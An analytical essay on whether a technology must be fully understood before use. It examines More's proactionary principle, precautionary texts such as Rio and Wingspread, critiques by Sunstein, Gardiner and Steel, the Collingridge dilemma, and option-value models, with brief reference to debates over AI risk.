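# Must a technology be fully understood before it is used? The argument from human progress and its place in AI governance

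## The argument and the rules it opposes

The argument from human progress is a reply to demands for caution about new technology. People have always used tools, medicines and machines that they could not explain. If they had waited to understand each one completely, they would have gone without much of what they now depend on. For example, bakers raised dough with yeast for thousands of years before nineteenth-century biologists showed that yeast is a living organism whose fermentation makes the gas that lifts the loaf. Banning its use until then would have deprived people of a staple food and brought them very little benefit. Defenders of the argument conclude that complete understanding should not be a condition of use.

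The argument from human progress opposes what can be called the full-understanding standard, the rule that people may use a technology only once they know completely how it works and what it will do. Critics of environmental regulation made the argument about pesticides and genetically modified crops, and opponents of restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) now make it too. It counts against a real position only if someone defends that standard, and few people have, at least explicitly.

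### More's proactionary principle

Max More, a futurist and transhumanist philosopher (transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits), turned the argument into a policy principle. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) grew out of a 2004 conference of his Extropy Institute, where participants criticised the precautionary principle and wanted a replacement.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective measures against serious harm before scientists are certain of the harm. Max More claims that progress would have stopped if authorities had applied it widely in the past. He says people would lack chlorinated water free of pathogens, electricity, X-rays, and any "travel beyond the range of walking". He asserts what officials of the time would have decided without working through any of these cases, and whether he is right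 depends on which precautionary rule one imagines them following.

More lists ten component principles, despite announcing nine. The one most important to the argument concerns the burden of proof. More argues that because the freedom to innovate is valuable, the burden "belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". They must produce the evidence, and if there is not enough of it, the decision goes in the innovator's favour.

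Several of the other principles concern how to gather evidence. Decision makers should use structured forecasts, disinterested experts and audits. They should count the opportunities that a society loses when it abandons a technology, along with the risks of whatever replaces it, and treat natural and technological risks on the same basis. The remaining principles mostly rank the risks. Known and proven threats come before hypothetical ones, threats to human life come before threats to other species, and immediate threats come before distant ones. Regulators should consider restrictions only where a possible impact has "both significant probability and severity", and if the activity also brings benefits, they should discount the impact by how feasibly people could adapt to it. Any decision should include a trigger for later review.

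This ranking favours new technologies because it puts hypothetical dangers last, and the dangers of an untried technology are hypothetical almost by definition until somebody has studied them or suffered from them. Although More ranks irreversible effects above temporary ones, he leaves the balance between certainty and irreversibility to a judgement of expected value, which requires probabilities that nobody yet has.

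More still wants people to address bad side effects, but through "compensation and remediation instead of prohibition". He also values learning by use, the knowledge about a technology that people can gain only by operating it. His principle resembles permissionless innovation, the policy that anyone may introduce a new technology by default and that authorities restrict it only after someone has shown harm. More's principle as written is slightly less permissive, since a good forecast of a probable and severe impact could justify a restriction before any harm occurs.

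### What the Rio and Wingspread texts require

More quotes two precautionary texts by name. Governments that met in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 proclaimed the first, the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Its Principle 15 covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Where such threats exist, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. (More's quotation stops just before the words that confine the measures to the environment.)

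That sentence bars governments from using one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not require anyone to understand a technology before using it. A government may still decline a measure because it costs too much for what it achieves, and states need to apply the approach only "according to their capabilities". Principle 17 does call for an environmental impact assessment in advance if an activity is likely to have a significant adverse impact and needs a national authority's decision, but the authority can grant a permit even if the assessment leaves questions open.

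The Wingspread statement is more demanding. In January 1998 a group of 32 scholars, scientists, activists and treaty negotiators met at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin, and agreed on the text in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They called for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They did not say how serious a threat had to be, and they included no clause about cost. They also moved the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of the activity, without specifying exactly what the proponent must prove.

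More's copy of the statement leaves out the word "fully", and he dates the statement to 1999. The word shows that the signatories assume somebody already knows part of the causal link. Omitting it makes the statement easier to apply to threats for which nobody has any causal evidence.

Both texts allow people to restrict an activity without knowing everything about it, while the full-understanding standard concerns how much they must know before they begin one. A person can believe that regulators should act on incomplete evidence of harm and also that bakers don't need a theory of yeast to use it.

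*The Precautionary Principle in Action*, a handbook by Tickner, Raffensperger and Myers for the same network, explains why they wanted a lower bar for restriction. By convention, scientists want to be 95 per cent sure that a result is not due to chance before they claim a cause. Regulators who copy this convention avoid false positives (restricting something harmless) but make more false negatives (failing to restrict something harmful).

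The "precautionary measures" in the handbook range from weak ones, such as intensive study of a problem, to strong ones, such as a ban. They also include tests before sale, like those American law requires for new drugs. The handbook calls the principle a "speed bump" for new technology. It answers the objection that precaution would send people back to the Stone Age by saying that some technologies would reach the market more slowly and others would disappear from it.

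More's "weak" and "strong" refer instead to the harm that triggers the rule. A weak version applies only to serious or irreversible harm and a strong version to any harm, so Rio is weak and Wingspread is strong. A strong version can still lead to a mild measure, such as a study.

The Wingspread statement, the stricter of the two texts, would not necessarily have blocked one of More's own examples, the chlorination of drinking water. It required an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action" (More's list contains a nearly identical clause). For a city's water supply, the alternative to a disinfectant was water that carried disease, and officials who followed the procedure honestly would have had to consider that. They might still have refused chlorine, since its proponents carried the burden of proof, but the wording did not oblige them to. Chlorine was still a plausible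 example for More to choose. Among their examples of bans, Tickner and colleagues list a recommendation by a joint commission of the United States and Canada to phase out industrial chlorine chemistry around the Great Lakes.

### The no-harm version and its holders

More also quotes a far stricter formulation, which would permit no new technology unless "we can scientifically prove that no harm to health or environment will result". This rule really would have stopped electricity, because nobody can supply such a proof. The Asian Development Bank (2016) notes that it is virtually impossible to prove scientifically that a food or product is safe, so scientists look for evidence of harm instead. More does not name the formulation's author, so it is unclear who has held this view.

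The closest official wording predates Rio and comes from the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), which 111 states supported and only the United States opposed, with 18 abstentions. For activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature, the charter provides that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". This is almost word for word the full-understanding standard as applied to effects, but it covers only activities that already look dangerous. The same paragraph also requires proponents to show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, which would be an odd requirement if only harmless activities could go ahead.

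Campaigning organisations have come close to requiring full understanding before use through the burden of proof. Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) places on the proponent the burden of proof "as to the harmlessness of the activity" whenever an activity potentially threatens health or the environment. The club's board then repeats the Rio Declaration's sentence about scientific certainty without the word "cost-effective". When it announced the Wingspread statement, the Science and Environmental Health Network wrote that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", which goes further than the statement does. Greenpeace's *Precaution and Innovation* (2011) requires people to avoid even "the potential for harm", but only where damage to ecosystems would be serious or irreversible.

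Tickner and colleagues waver on what proponents of an activity must prove. In one passage, proponents should prove that it will cause no "undue harm", which allows some harm. In another, they would have to demonstrate "safety and necessity up front". In response to the objection that nobody can prove anything safe, Tickner and colleagues fall back on the claim that one can at least show that a safer alternative exists.

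How close these positions are to the full-understanding standard depends on what counts as a threat. If the mere possibility of harm is enough, every new technology qualifies, and innovators must prove that theirs is harmless. A 2005 definition from UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science, reproduced in New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle*, sets a higher threshold by requiring harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". Beyleveld and Brownsword's *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning* reports a finer scale from a German assessment of herbicide-resistant crops. Probabilistic risks are supported by both theory and experience, hypothetical risks by accepted theory but no experience that would establish a probability, and speculative risks by neither. If speculative risks are enough to place the burden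 of proof on innovators, the result in practice is the rule that More feared.

So positions close to the one More attacked do exist, mostly among campaigners, but not in the two texts he names. Beyleveld and Brownsword also quote a US presidential commission on bioethics, which in 2010 rejected any approach that "blocks technological progress until all possible risks are known and neutralized". The commission also rejected the unlimited pursuit of progress, and preferred to assess benefits and risks both before and after a project begins.

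### When people know enough to act

Between those extremes, the dispute is about how much people must know about a new technology to justify going ahead with it, a question the philosophers Holbrook and Briggle (2013) take up in *Knowing and acting*. Acting too soon causes avoidable harm, and waiting too long forfeits benefits.

Holbrook and Briggle use the example of hydraulic fracturing, in which engineers pump fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. The first experimental trial, in Kansas in 1947, gave unimpressive results. The engineers carried on because earlier work with explosives and acids had looked promising, and in 1949 they treated 332 wells and raised average production by 75 per cent. They were never "acting in the dark", but their knowledge was about the effect they wanted, and they knew little about what the chemicals might do to groundwater or what would happen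 to the fluid that flowed back up the well. Holbrook and Briggle observe that how much knowledge of such side effects people demand is likely to depend on their interests, since the companies collect the gains and do not bear the full burden of the contamination.

Holbrook and Briggle, in *Knowledge kills action*, a later version of the essay, place the precautionary and proactionary principles on a spectrum, with a "cartoon version" of each at either end. Nobody seriously proposes spreading unknown chemicals without any prior knowledge of their properties, or halting all industry. Between these extremes, they argue, the principles differ in degree. Both call for inspection, but at different stages. More had urged his readers to let the flowers of innovation grow and inspect them for infestation, whereas a precautionary regulator would inspect the seeds.

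Official practice gives this reading some support. When the European Commission set out its use of the precautionary principle in 2000, it treated the decision to act as political. As Holbrook and Briggle recount, it then required the resulting measures to be proportionate, consistent and non-discriminatory, with an analysis of costs and benefits and continued monitoring of the science. Many of these requirements resemble those on More's list, and More's proportionality clause leaves regulators plenty of room to impose restrictions.

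The convergence is most convincing where there is plenty of evidence. Where there is little, the two principles lead to opposite results because their defaults differ. One restricts a technology until it is shown to be safe, while the other permits it until it is shown to be harmful. At the time of the essay, Texas and Pennsylvania allowed fracking and dealt with problems as they arose, while New York imposed a moratorium and waited for impact studies.

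Holbrook and Briggle prefer to speak of a "burden of risk", which they divide into practical questions: who should pay for the studies, whether the studies must come before the activity, how much evidence is enough, and who is responsible for any harm. They want the parties to settle these questions case by case. This is better than arguing over principles, but nobody can say how much evidence is enough without saying what it should be evidence of.

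### Four things that understanding can mean

Understanding a technology can mean at least four things, and a person may understand it in some of these senses but not others. A pressure cooker illustrates the differences.

A cook has mechanistic understanding of a pressure cooker if she knows why it works, including what its parts do and how they interact. The sealed lid traps steam, which raises the pressure, so water boils at about 120 °C instead of 100 °C and softens the food sooner. Many cooks know none of this but have track-record knowledge. They and their neighbours have cooked beans this way for years, so they know how reliably the cooker works without knowing why. This knowledge applies only to the conditions in which they gained it. A cook learns little from years of cooking beans about how the cooker will handle a food that froths and clogs the vent.

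A worst-case bound is a justified limit on how bad the outcome can be. For example, the manufacturer of a pressure cooker fits a safety valve that opens well below the pressure at which the pot would burst, and adds another release in case the valve sticks. An engineer who has tested the releases and the strength of the pot can say that it will not burst while either release works, whatever is inside. She needs some mechanistic understanding of steel and springs, but she does not need to know why beans soften. Her bound covers only bursting, so the pot could still scald someone.

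Finally, the cook may be able to detect a failure and correct it. If she smells burning, she turns off the heat and loses a stew. This works because the warning arrives in time and the damage is small. She can't correct a burst pot in time, so she relies on the valve to prevent one.

The bakers in the opening example lacked only one of the four, an understanding of how yeast works. They had centuries of experience, good reason to think that a failed dough could at worst spoil some meals, and the option of throwing it away. Their success is evidence that people can manage without understanding the mechanism when they have the other three, but it is not evidence about a technology with no track record, no known limit on the harm it could do, and no means of correction.

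The Wingspread signatories expected gaps in mechanistic knowledge, which their phrase about cause and effect presupposes. The tools that Tickner and colleagues recommend mostly require things other than mechanistic knowledge. Tests before sale begin a track record. A bond for "the worst possible consequences of an activity" gives a company a reason to work out how bad the damage could be, although the bond itself only pays for it. A duty to monitor effects, report them and act on them provides for detecting and correcting problems.

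More's case for learning by use also assumes that people can "adapt to and remedy any undesirable side-effects". This assumption fails for irreversible harm, so Tickner and colleagues want any human intervention in an ecosystem to be reversible.

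## Does the argument follow? Logical analysis

People usually present the argument from human progress as a few examples followed by a verdict. Written out in steps, it looks like this:

1. People have often used technologies that they did not fully understand.
2. Many of those technologies brought large benefits, which people would have lost, or gained much later, if they had had to understand them first.
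3. A rule that would have cost people so much and protected them from so little is not acceptable as a condition on every technology.
4. Therefore, full understanding is not an acceptable condition on every technology.
5. Therefore, the fact that people do not understand this particular technology is no reason for restraint.

Step 4 follows from the first three, because a single good counterexample refutes a rule meant for every case, and yeast is one. Step 5, which is often left unstated, does not follow. Surgeons don't need a scan before every operation, but a missing scan is still a reason to postpone brain surgery.

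Suppose a tanker has spilled oil along a coast, and a company offers the clean-up crew a new engineered bacterium that digests oil. It works in the company's tanks, but nobody knows how long it would survive at sea or what else it would consume. The company's biologists understand this bacterium far better than medieval bakers understood yeast. The crew still has more reason to hesitate than the bakers had, because a baker could throw away a bad batch of dough, but nobody could collect the bacteria from the sea. So step 4 can be true while step 5 is false.

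"No reason for restraint" can also mean either that ignorance alone does not justify a ban, which is plausible, or that it does not justify any restraint at all. The second claim does not follow from the first, because restraint includes milder measures, such as a trial in an enclosed lagoon. The crew may have good reason to run that trial even if they should not ban the bacterium.

### The missing premises

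Someone who wants to reach step 5 has to add at least three claims about the technology in question:

- If it does harm, somebody will notice and trace the harm to its cause in time to act.
- The harm done by then will be limited.
- People will be able to stop the harm and make good the damage, and they will actually do so.

All three claims are true of bread, but each can fail separately. The claim about noticing is false of asbestos, because the lung diseases it causes can take decades to appear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that by the time scientists had established such links, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. When a dam bursts, everyone notices immediately, but the harm is not limited. The claim about correction is false of the bacterium. If all three claims hold, the worst result of going ahead is a limited and temporary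 harm, and people can ask whether the benefits are worth it.

None of these claims requires mechanistic understanding, but each needs evidence. For example, if tests showed that the bacterium dies in cold water, the crew could be confident that winter would end any outbreak, even without knowing why the cold kills it.

People who disagree about technology often disagree about who has to supply this evidence. In Briggle, Fuller and colleagues' *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (2013), Steve Fuller argues that this choice is partly about evidence but also expresses a view of where society should be going. He is probably right about how people choose, but their choice doesn't affect whether the bacterium will survive the winter.

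The economist Tyler Cowen came close to stating step 5 in a post about AI. He wrote that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, that going ahead with fire was good on balance, and that "we should take the plunge". Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), reduces this to the claim that the situation is completely uncertain and therefore will be fine. His counterexample is an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, and they would not find that reassuring.

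Alexander looks for a better argument in Cowen's post and considers two possibilities. The first is that disaster is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is one per cent. This works only if the outcomes are equally likely, and anyone can lower the figure by inventing more harmless outcomes. The second is that people should treat the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Alexander compares this to doctors who said early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence of spread between humans, when nobody had yet done a study.

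Cowen is more fairly read as warning against a bias. He says it is easier to describe how things might fall apart than how they might hold together, so people who speculate for long enough become gloomy. That is a reason to trust detailed predictions of doom less, but it isn't evidence that any harm would be noticeable, limited or correctable. A reader's comment on the forum post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* adds that radical uncertainty about AI safety should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic.

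Alexander himself advises assigning a probability of 50 per cent under total uncertainty, which has the same defect as the list of a hundred outcomes. If the crew divides the possibilities into "the bacterium spreads" and "it does not", the chance of spreading is a half. If they divide them into "it spreads north", "it spreads south" and "it does not spread", the chance becomes two thirds, although they have learned nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar criticism, that treating unknown outcomes as equally probable creates an illusion of control.

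### Why nobody can understand a technology completely

Critics of the full-understanding standard also argue that nobody could ever meet it. If they are right, the standard would permanently ban every technology, and step 4 is true even without the examples from history.

One reason is that some knowledge comes only from use. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, and a company tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that none of them has the reaction is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74 per cent. If a million people then took the drug, about a hundred would die. Larger trials would help, but a trial large enough to detect every rare effect would amount to general use.

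Critics of precaution infer from cases like this that regulators who demand proof of safety in advance interfere with the trial and error that innovation depends on. People do have to try things, but they can start on a small scale, and they learn only if somebody keeps track of the results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, who points out that a company has an incentive to collect information if it must show that its product is safe, but may deliberately avoid collecting it if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. So permission by default can reduce the learning that its defenders hope for.

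Another reason is that a technology's effects depend on how people respond to it. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) illustrates the same point about regulations with the example of arsenic in American drinking water. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that a stricter limit would be so expensive that some water companies would close. Their customers would then dig private wells, where the water could contain even more arsenic. A chemist who knew everything about arsenic could not have predicted this, because it depended on what companies and households would decide. Likewise, an engineer with a complete mechanistic understanding of a new machine still wouldn't know all the effects it would have once people used it.

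Finally, nobody fully understands the consequences of waiting. The crew that refuses the bacterium leaves oil on the shore without knowing exactly what the oil will do. If people had to understand all the consequences of a choice before making it, they could neither go ahead nor wait. The paragraph of the UN General Assembly's charter for nature that requires full understanding of an activity's adverse effects doesn't require the same understanding of the effects of going without it.

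For these reasons, full understanding is the wrong standard even for dangerous technologies. A permanent ban might still be right for a few of them, but the danger would have to justify it, since people don't fully understand safe technologies either.

They do not show that people should stop trying to find out more. The crew can't learn everything about the bacterium, but it can learn whether the bacterium survives in cold seawater, and that might be enough to decide what to do. Most defenders of precaution ask for this kind of limited evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, innovators would have to show, up to some threshold, that the activity is safe, and it is a common misconception that they would have to prove this with absolute certainty. The threshold could be too high, but critics have to explain why it is in the case at hand.

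### Sunstein's paralysis objection

Sunstein turns the point about waiting into an objection to precaution in general. He does not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's sentence about scientific certainty, which he regards as a truism that is useful against people who demand proof of harm. He objects to a strong version, which requires governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He adds that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility, because the strong version would otherwise be absurd.

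He then argues that every option, including strict regulation and doing nothing, carries a risk of this kind, so the strong principle forbids them all. He writes that it leads "in no direction at all".

Regulation can create risks by depriving people of benefits. Requiring long tests before a drug goes on sale protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Many people believe that blocking genetically modified crops would lead to deaths, because the crops could make food cheaper and healthier. Regulation can also push people towards dangerous substitutes. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US government tried to ban asbestos, a court noted that many of the substitutes were known to cause cancer. In the oil spill case, the strong principle forbids the crew both to release the bacterium, because it might spread, and to hold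 it back, because the oil might do lasting damage.

Sunstein argues that so many people find the principle helpful because they see only some of the risks. Losses bother them more than missed gains, they think of nature as benign, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind. They also ignore how unlikely a bad outcome is and overlook the side effects of regulation.

This explanation reconciles Sunstein's objection with More's claim that precaution would have stopped progress. An official who considered only the dangers of the new technology would have blocked it, while one who applied the precautionary principle to every option would have found that it ruled them all out. That result doesn't justify going ahead with the technology. Sunstein says he isn't claiming the benefits of genetically modified food outweigh its risks, only that a strong version of the principle counts against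 both allowing the food and restricting it.

The economist Alan Randall, whose reply the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, says that Sunstein attacks a straw man. He argues that most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that in the historical cases the harms of acting and of not acting were rarely equal. Randall is right about most official texts, but Sunstein quotes an advocate of the strong version, the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that governments should prevent activities with uncertain but significant risks "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". That is nearly the no-harm rule that More quoted without naming its author.

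Other replies are weaker, as the philosopher Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). One is that the principle should apply only above a fixed level of evidence, but the evidence that a precaution is itself harmful may also reach that level. Another is that people should consider only the danger that matters in the context. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection can ignore antibiotic resistance. Steel answers that nobody has a good reason to ignore a plausible and significant harm, and that this is exactly what Sunstein complained people do. A third reply relies on the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but regulating is also an action, so the idea counts against harmful regulations as well.

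### Gardiner's conditions for guarding against the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the paralysis by restricting precaution to a narrow set of cases. He starts from a rule of decision theory called maximin, which tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here is how the rule applies to the oil spill, assuming that cleaning by hand is slow but reliable:

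| Option | If the bacterium would die out with the oil | If the bacterium would survive and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Release the bacterium | Clean beaches within weeks | Shellfish beds lost for good |
| Clean by hand | Clean beaches in three years | Clean beaches in three years |

At worst, releasing the bacterium permanently destroys the shellfish beds, while cleaning by hand means a three-year wait, so maximin selects cleaning by hand.

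Maximin is far too cautious to use as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another worth 15 or 5. Following maximin means choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore uses maximin only when four conditions hold, the first three taken from the political philosopher John Rawls and the fourth his own.

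First, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, as would be the case if nobody had released anything like the bacterium before. Second, the decision makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. If the coast will recover within three years anyway, a quicker recovery may not matter much to the government, though it would matter to a fishing family that would go bankrupt in the meantime. Third, the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, such as the loss of the shellfish beds. Fourth, the threat must be realistic. The crew could cite a test in which the bacterium outlived the oil, but not a mere story about a plague of bacteria. If all four conditions hold, the crew should clean by hand.

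Now suppose that the oil is drifting towards the only beach where a rare turtle nests, and that cleaning by hand would come too late. The cautious option no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum, so Gardiner's rule does not apply. The rule also does not apply to early bakers, who faced no unacceptable outcome. More's example of electricity probably fails the rule's second condition, since people cared a lot about what they could gain from it. So the usual examples of progress do not count against Gardiner's version of precaution.

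Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule recommends it, so people learn nothing from it about harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects instead that a handful of practices from navigation capture people's intuitions about precaution better than any single rule. Both objections are serious if Gardiner's rule is meant to guide environmental policy in general. They matter less here, because anyone who infers from past progress that ignorance is never a reason for restraint has to deny that it is one even in the easy cases.

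Under Gardiner's first condition, precaution depends on not knowing the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues instead that people should give extra weight to worse outcomes even when they know the exact probabilities. On that view, a crew that knew the bacterium had a one in a thousand chance of destroying the shellfish beds could still reasonably refuse to use it. Full understanding would then be neither necessary for using a technology nor enough to justify using it.

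### Steel's proportionality and consistency

Steel wants a precautionary principle that also works in hard cases. He treats it as a template with three blanks: how bad the harm would be, how much evidence there is for it, and what people should do about it. Filling in the blanks differently gives different versions of the principle. Every version must follow a more basic rule, that uncertainty should not be a reason not to act against serious threats.

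People must fill in the blanks proportionately, which for Steel means consistently and efficiently. Consistency means that the version they use to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution. Efficiency means that they should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel would have people first decide what harm they want to avoid, and then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent result.

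Suppose the crew wants to avoid irreversible damage to wildlife and begins with the lowest standard, the mere possibility of such damage. The bacterium could cause it, but so could dozens of workers trampling the shore, so this version rules out both options and fails the consistency test. This is the paralysis Sunstein describes, and Steel's remedy is to raise the standard.

The crew now asks for some scientific evidence of irreversible damage. The tank test provides it for the bacterium, while studies of earlier spills show that wildlife returned after workers cleaned by hand. This version therefore rules out releasing the bacterium into the open sea but allows cleaning by hand. If it also allows using the bacterium inside a sealed lagoon, the crew should choose the cheaper of the two permitted methods on grounds of efficiency.

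The turtles change the result again, because the crew now has evidence that cleaning by hand would be too slow to save the species. The same version therefore recommends against relying on it. A complete ban on the bacterium would fail the test, and the crew would have to look for another precaution, such as a strain that dies without a nutrient that only the crew can supply. The principle cannot justify a measure that no version of it can consistently recommend. Steel also applies this test to political arguments, and gives the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example of an action that would need to pass it.

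Steel therefore accepts that the version Sunstein attacks is incoherent, but not that every useful version is. His method has a weakness when the technology is new. Raising the standard of evidence may exclude dangers that nobody has studied and keep the familiar ones. For example, decades of research might have documented some permanent damage from cleaning beaches by hand, while the bacterium had been tested only once, with a reassuring result. The crew would then reject the familiar method and accept the new one mainly because they knew less about it. Steel's basic rule about uncertainty should discourage this, but the consistency test alone does not prevent it.

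### The Collingridge dilemma

Gardiner and Steel both describe a decision at a single moment. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980 what happens as a technology spreads. Early on, people can control it easily, because few depend on it and its design can still change. But they know too little about its effects to decide what to control. Later they know the effects, but by then the technology is so embedded in economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive.

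His example was the motor car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission counted the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads among the worst problems they caused. The commissioners could not foresee what traffic would do to cities. By the time later officials could see these effects, millions of people had chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they could drive.

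This is a problem for people who want to permit technologies until somebody shows harm, because they plan to act when acting is hardest. They assume that people can correct mistakes, which may be false even if the damage is physically reversible. If a government banned cars, the air would soon be cleaner, but no government will do it.

People who want to restrict technologies early also face this problem. Their rules may address minor effects and miss more important ones, and they can't solve this by waiting for complete knowledge, because some of that knowledge comes only from use.

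Collingridge concluded that people should focus less on predicting a technology's effects and more on keeping it easy to change. He advised them to look for errors, prefer designs that are cheap to alter, and avoid depending on a technology before they have to.

The dilemma is weaker in some cases because people know enough early on to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to many historical cases in which there was already some evidence of harm, but opponents of regulation argued against acting because nobody had proved the link beyond doubt. Officials in those cases knew enough to begin with cheap measures, even if they did not know enough for a ban.

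Collingridge's advice also assumes there is time to correct a mistake. With cars, control became harder over decades, but the crew could lose control of the bacterium on the day they released it, so they would have to test it in the lagoon first.

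## When waiting pays: economic models of adoption under uncertainty

A crew that first tests its bacterium in a lagoon gives up a faster clean-up in exchange for information. Economists have studied this kind of trade-off since the 1970s. Gardiner's rule is for people who have no reliable probabilities, but most economic models assume that people can give each outcome at least a rough probability and revise it as evidence comes in. They can then use these probabilities to calculate whether the information is worth the delay.

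### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land that its owner can develop now or later. Nobody can undo the development, and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land in its wild state. Waiting lets the owner learn more about that value before she decides whether to build. Arrow and Fisher showed that preserving the land is therefore worth more than a calculation that ignores learning would suggest. Postponing a project can be right even if its expected return is positive and the owner is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average result. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar finding in the same year and named it the irreversibility effect.

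The OECD defines option value, in the version that Arrow, Fisher and Henry introduced, as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and people can learn more in the meantime. Option value can also count against a precaution, because precautions can be irreversible too. If a factory buys filters that have no other use and its smoke turns out to be harmless, it can't get the money back.

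### A pesticide for two seasons

Suppose a country's farmers could use a new pesticide for two seasons. There is a 0.9 probability that it is safe, in which case each season of use is worth 10, and a 0.1 probability that it is harmful. Whether it is harmful becomes clear after the first season. The table shows the farmers' expected payoff in different circumstances, ignoring interest. Losses are net of any gain in the harvest.

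| Circumstances | Full use from the first season | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss of 150; an outside study reveals the truth | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3 | Wait: 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Loss of only 20, and use can stop; an outside study reveals the truth | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 | Wait: 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Irreversible loss of 150; only use reveals the truth | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3 | Wait: 0 |
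| The same, with a trial on a tenth of the land; harm shrinks with scale | 3 | Trial: 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 15 = 8.4 |
| The same trial, but harm does not shrink with scale | 3 | Trial: 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 150 = −5.1 |

The loss of 150 could be the death of the region's bees. Using the pesticide now has a positive value, but if researchers abroad are about to finish a conclusive study, waiting for it is worth three times as much. On average, waiting loses the farmers 9 in harvests and saves them 15 in bees.

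If the worst that can happen is that the farmers spoil a crop worth 20 and then stop, they should start at once. Early bakers were in this position, with even less to lose.

If farmers can find out whether the pesticide kills bees only by using it, those who wait know nothing new by the second season. Using it then would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6, so they don't use it and end up with 0. Immediate use is better because it adds a second season of harvests, which is enough to outweigh the risk. The information gained from use doesn't contribute to this advantage, since the bees are already dead by the time anyone learns that the pesticide kills them.

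A trial gives the farmers information while they still have most of their bees, as long as the pesticide stays where they spray it. But if the product is a living fungus that would spread from one field to every hive, a small trial is worse than doing nothing, because it carries the full risk for only a tenth of the harvest.

The figure of 8.4 also depends on the trial being certain to reveal the harm. If it had only a one in ten chance of doing so, the farmers would still put the probability of harm at about 9 per cent after an uneventful trial, which is too high to justify going ahead. They would have lost an average of 0.6 on the trial without changing their decision.

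*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) compares two ways economists measure option value. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. For the farmers it is 9, because waiting is worth 9 with the study and 0 without it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's measure, developed for business investments, is the net value of waiting, which for the farmers is 9 − 3 = 6.

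### Does expecting to know more justify caution?

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that the prospect of scientists soon learning more justifies caution only under fairly restrictive conditions.

In their model, people consume a free product in two periods. Part of what they consume in the first period stays in their bodies or the soil and adds to what they consume in the second. The damage comes in the second period and is proportional to that total. At first nobody knows how toxic the product is, but research results arrive before people choose their second-period consumption. Gollier and colleagues compare two economies that differ only in how good the research will be, and ask whether the one that expects better research should consume less in the first period.

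Better research has two opposite effects on how much of a product people consume today. Through the wealth effect, people who will know more can adjust their later consumption to the facts, so they expect to be better off and worry less about consuming the product now. But their later exposure will also vary more with what the research finds, which makes their future less certain. Prudent people set something aside against an uncertain future, which here means consuming less today. Gollier and colleagues call this the precautionary effect.

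The balance depends on two features of people's preferences. Absolute risk aversion, A, measures how much someone dislikes a gamble, and absolute prudence, P, measures how strongly she saves in response to a riskier future. Formally, A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″, where v is the function that turns consumption into well-being. When the damage can take only two levels, or when the risk is small, better research reduces consumption today if P is greater than 2A and increases it if P is smaller than 2A.

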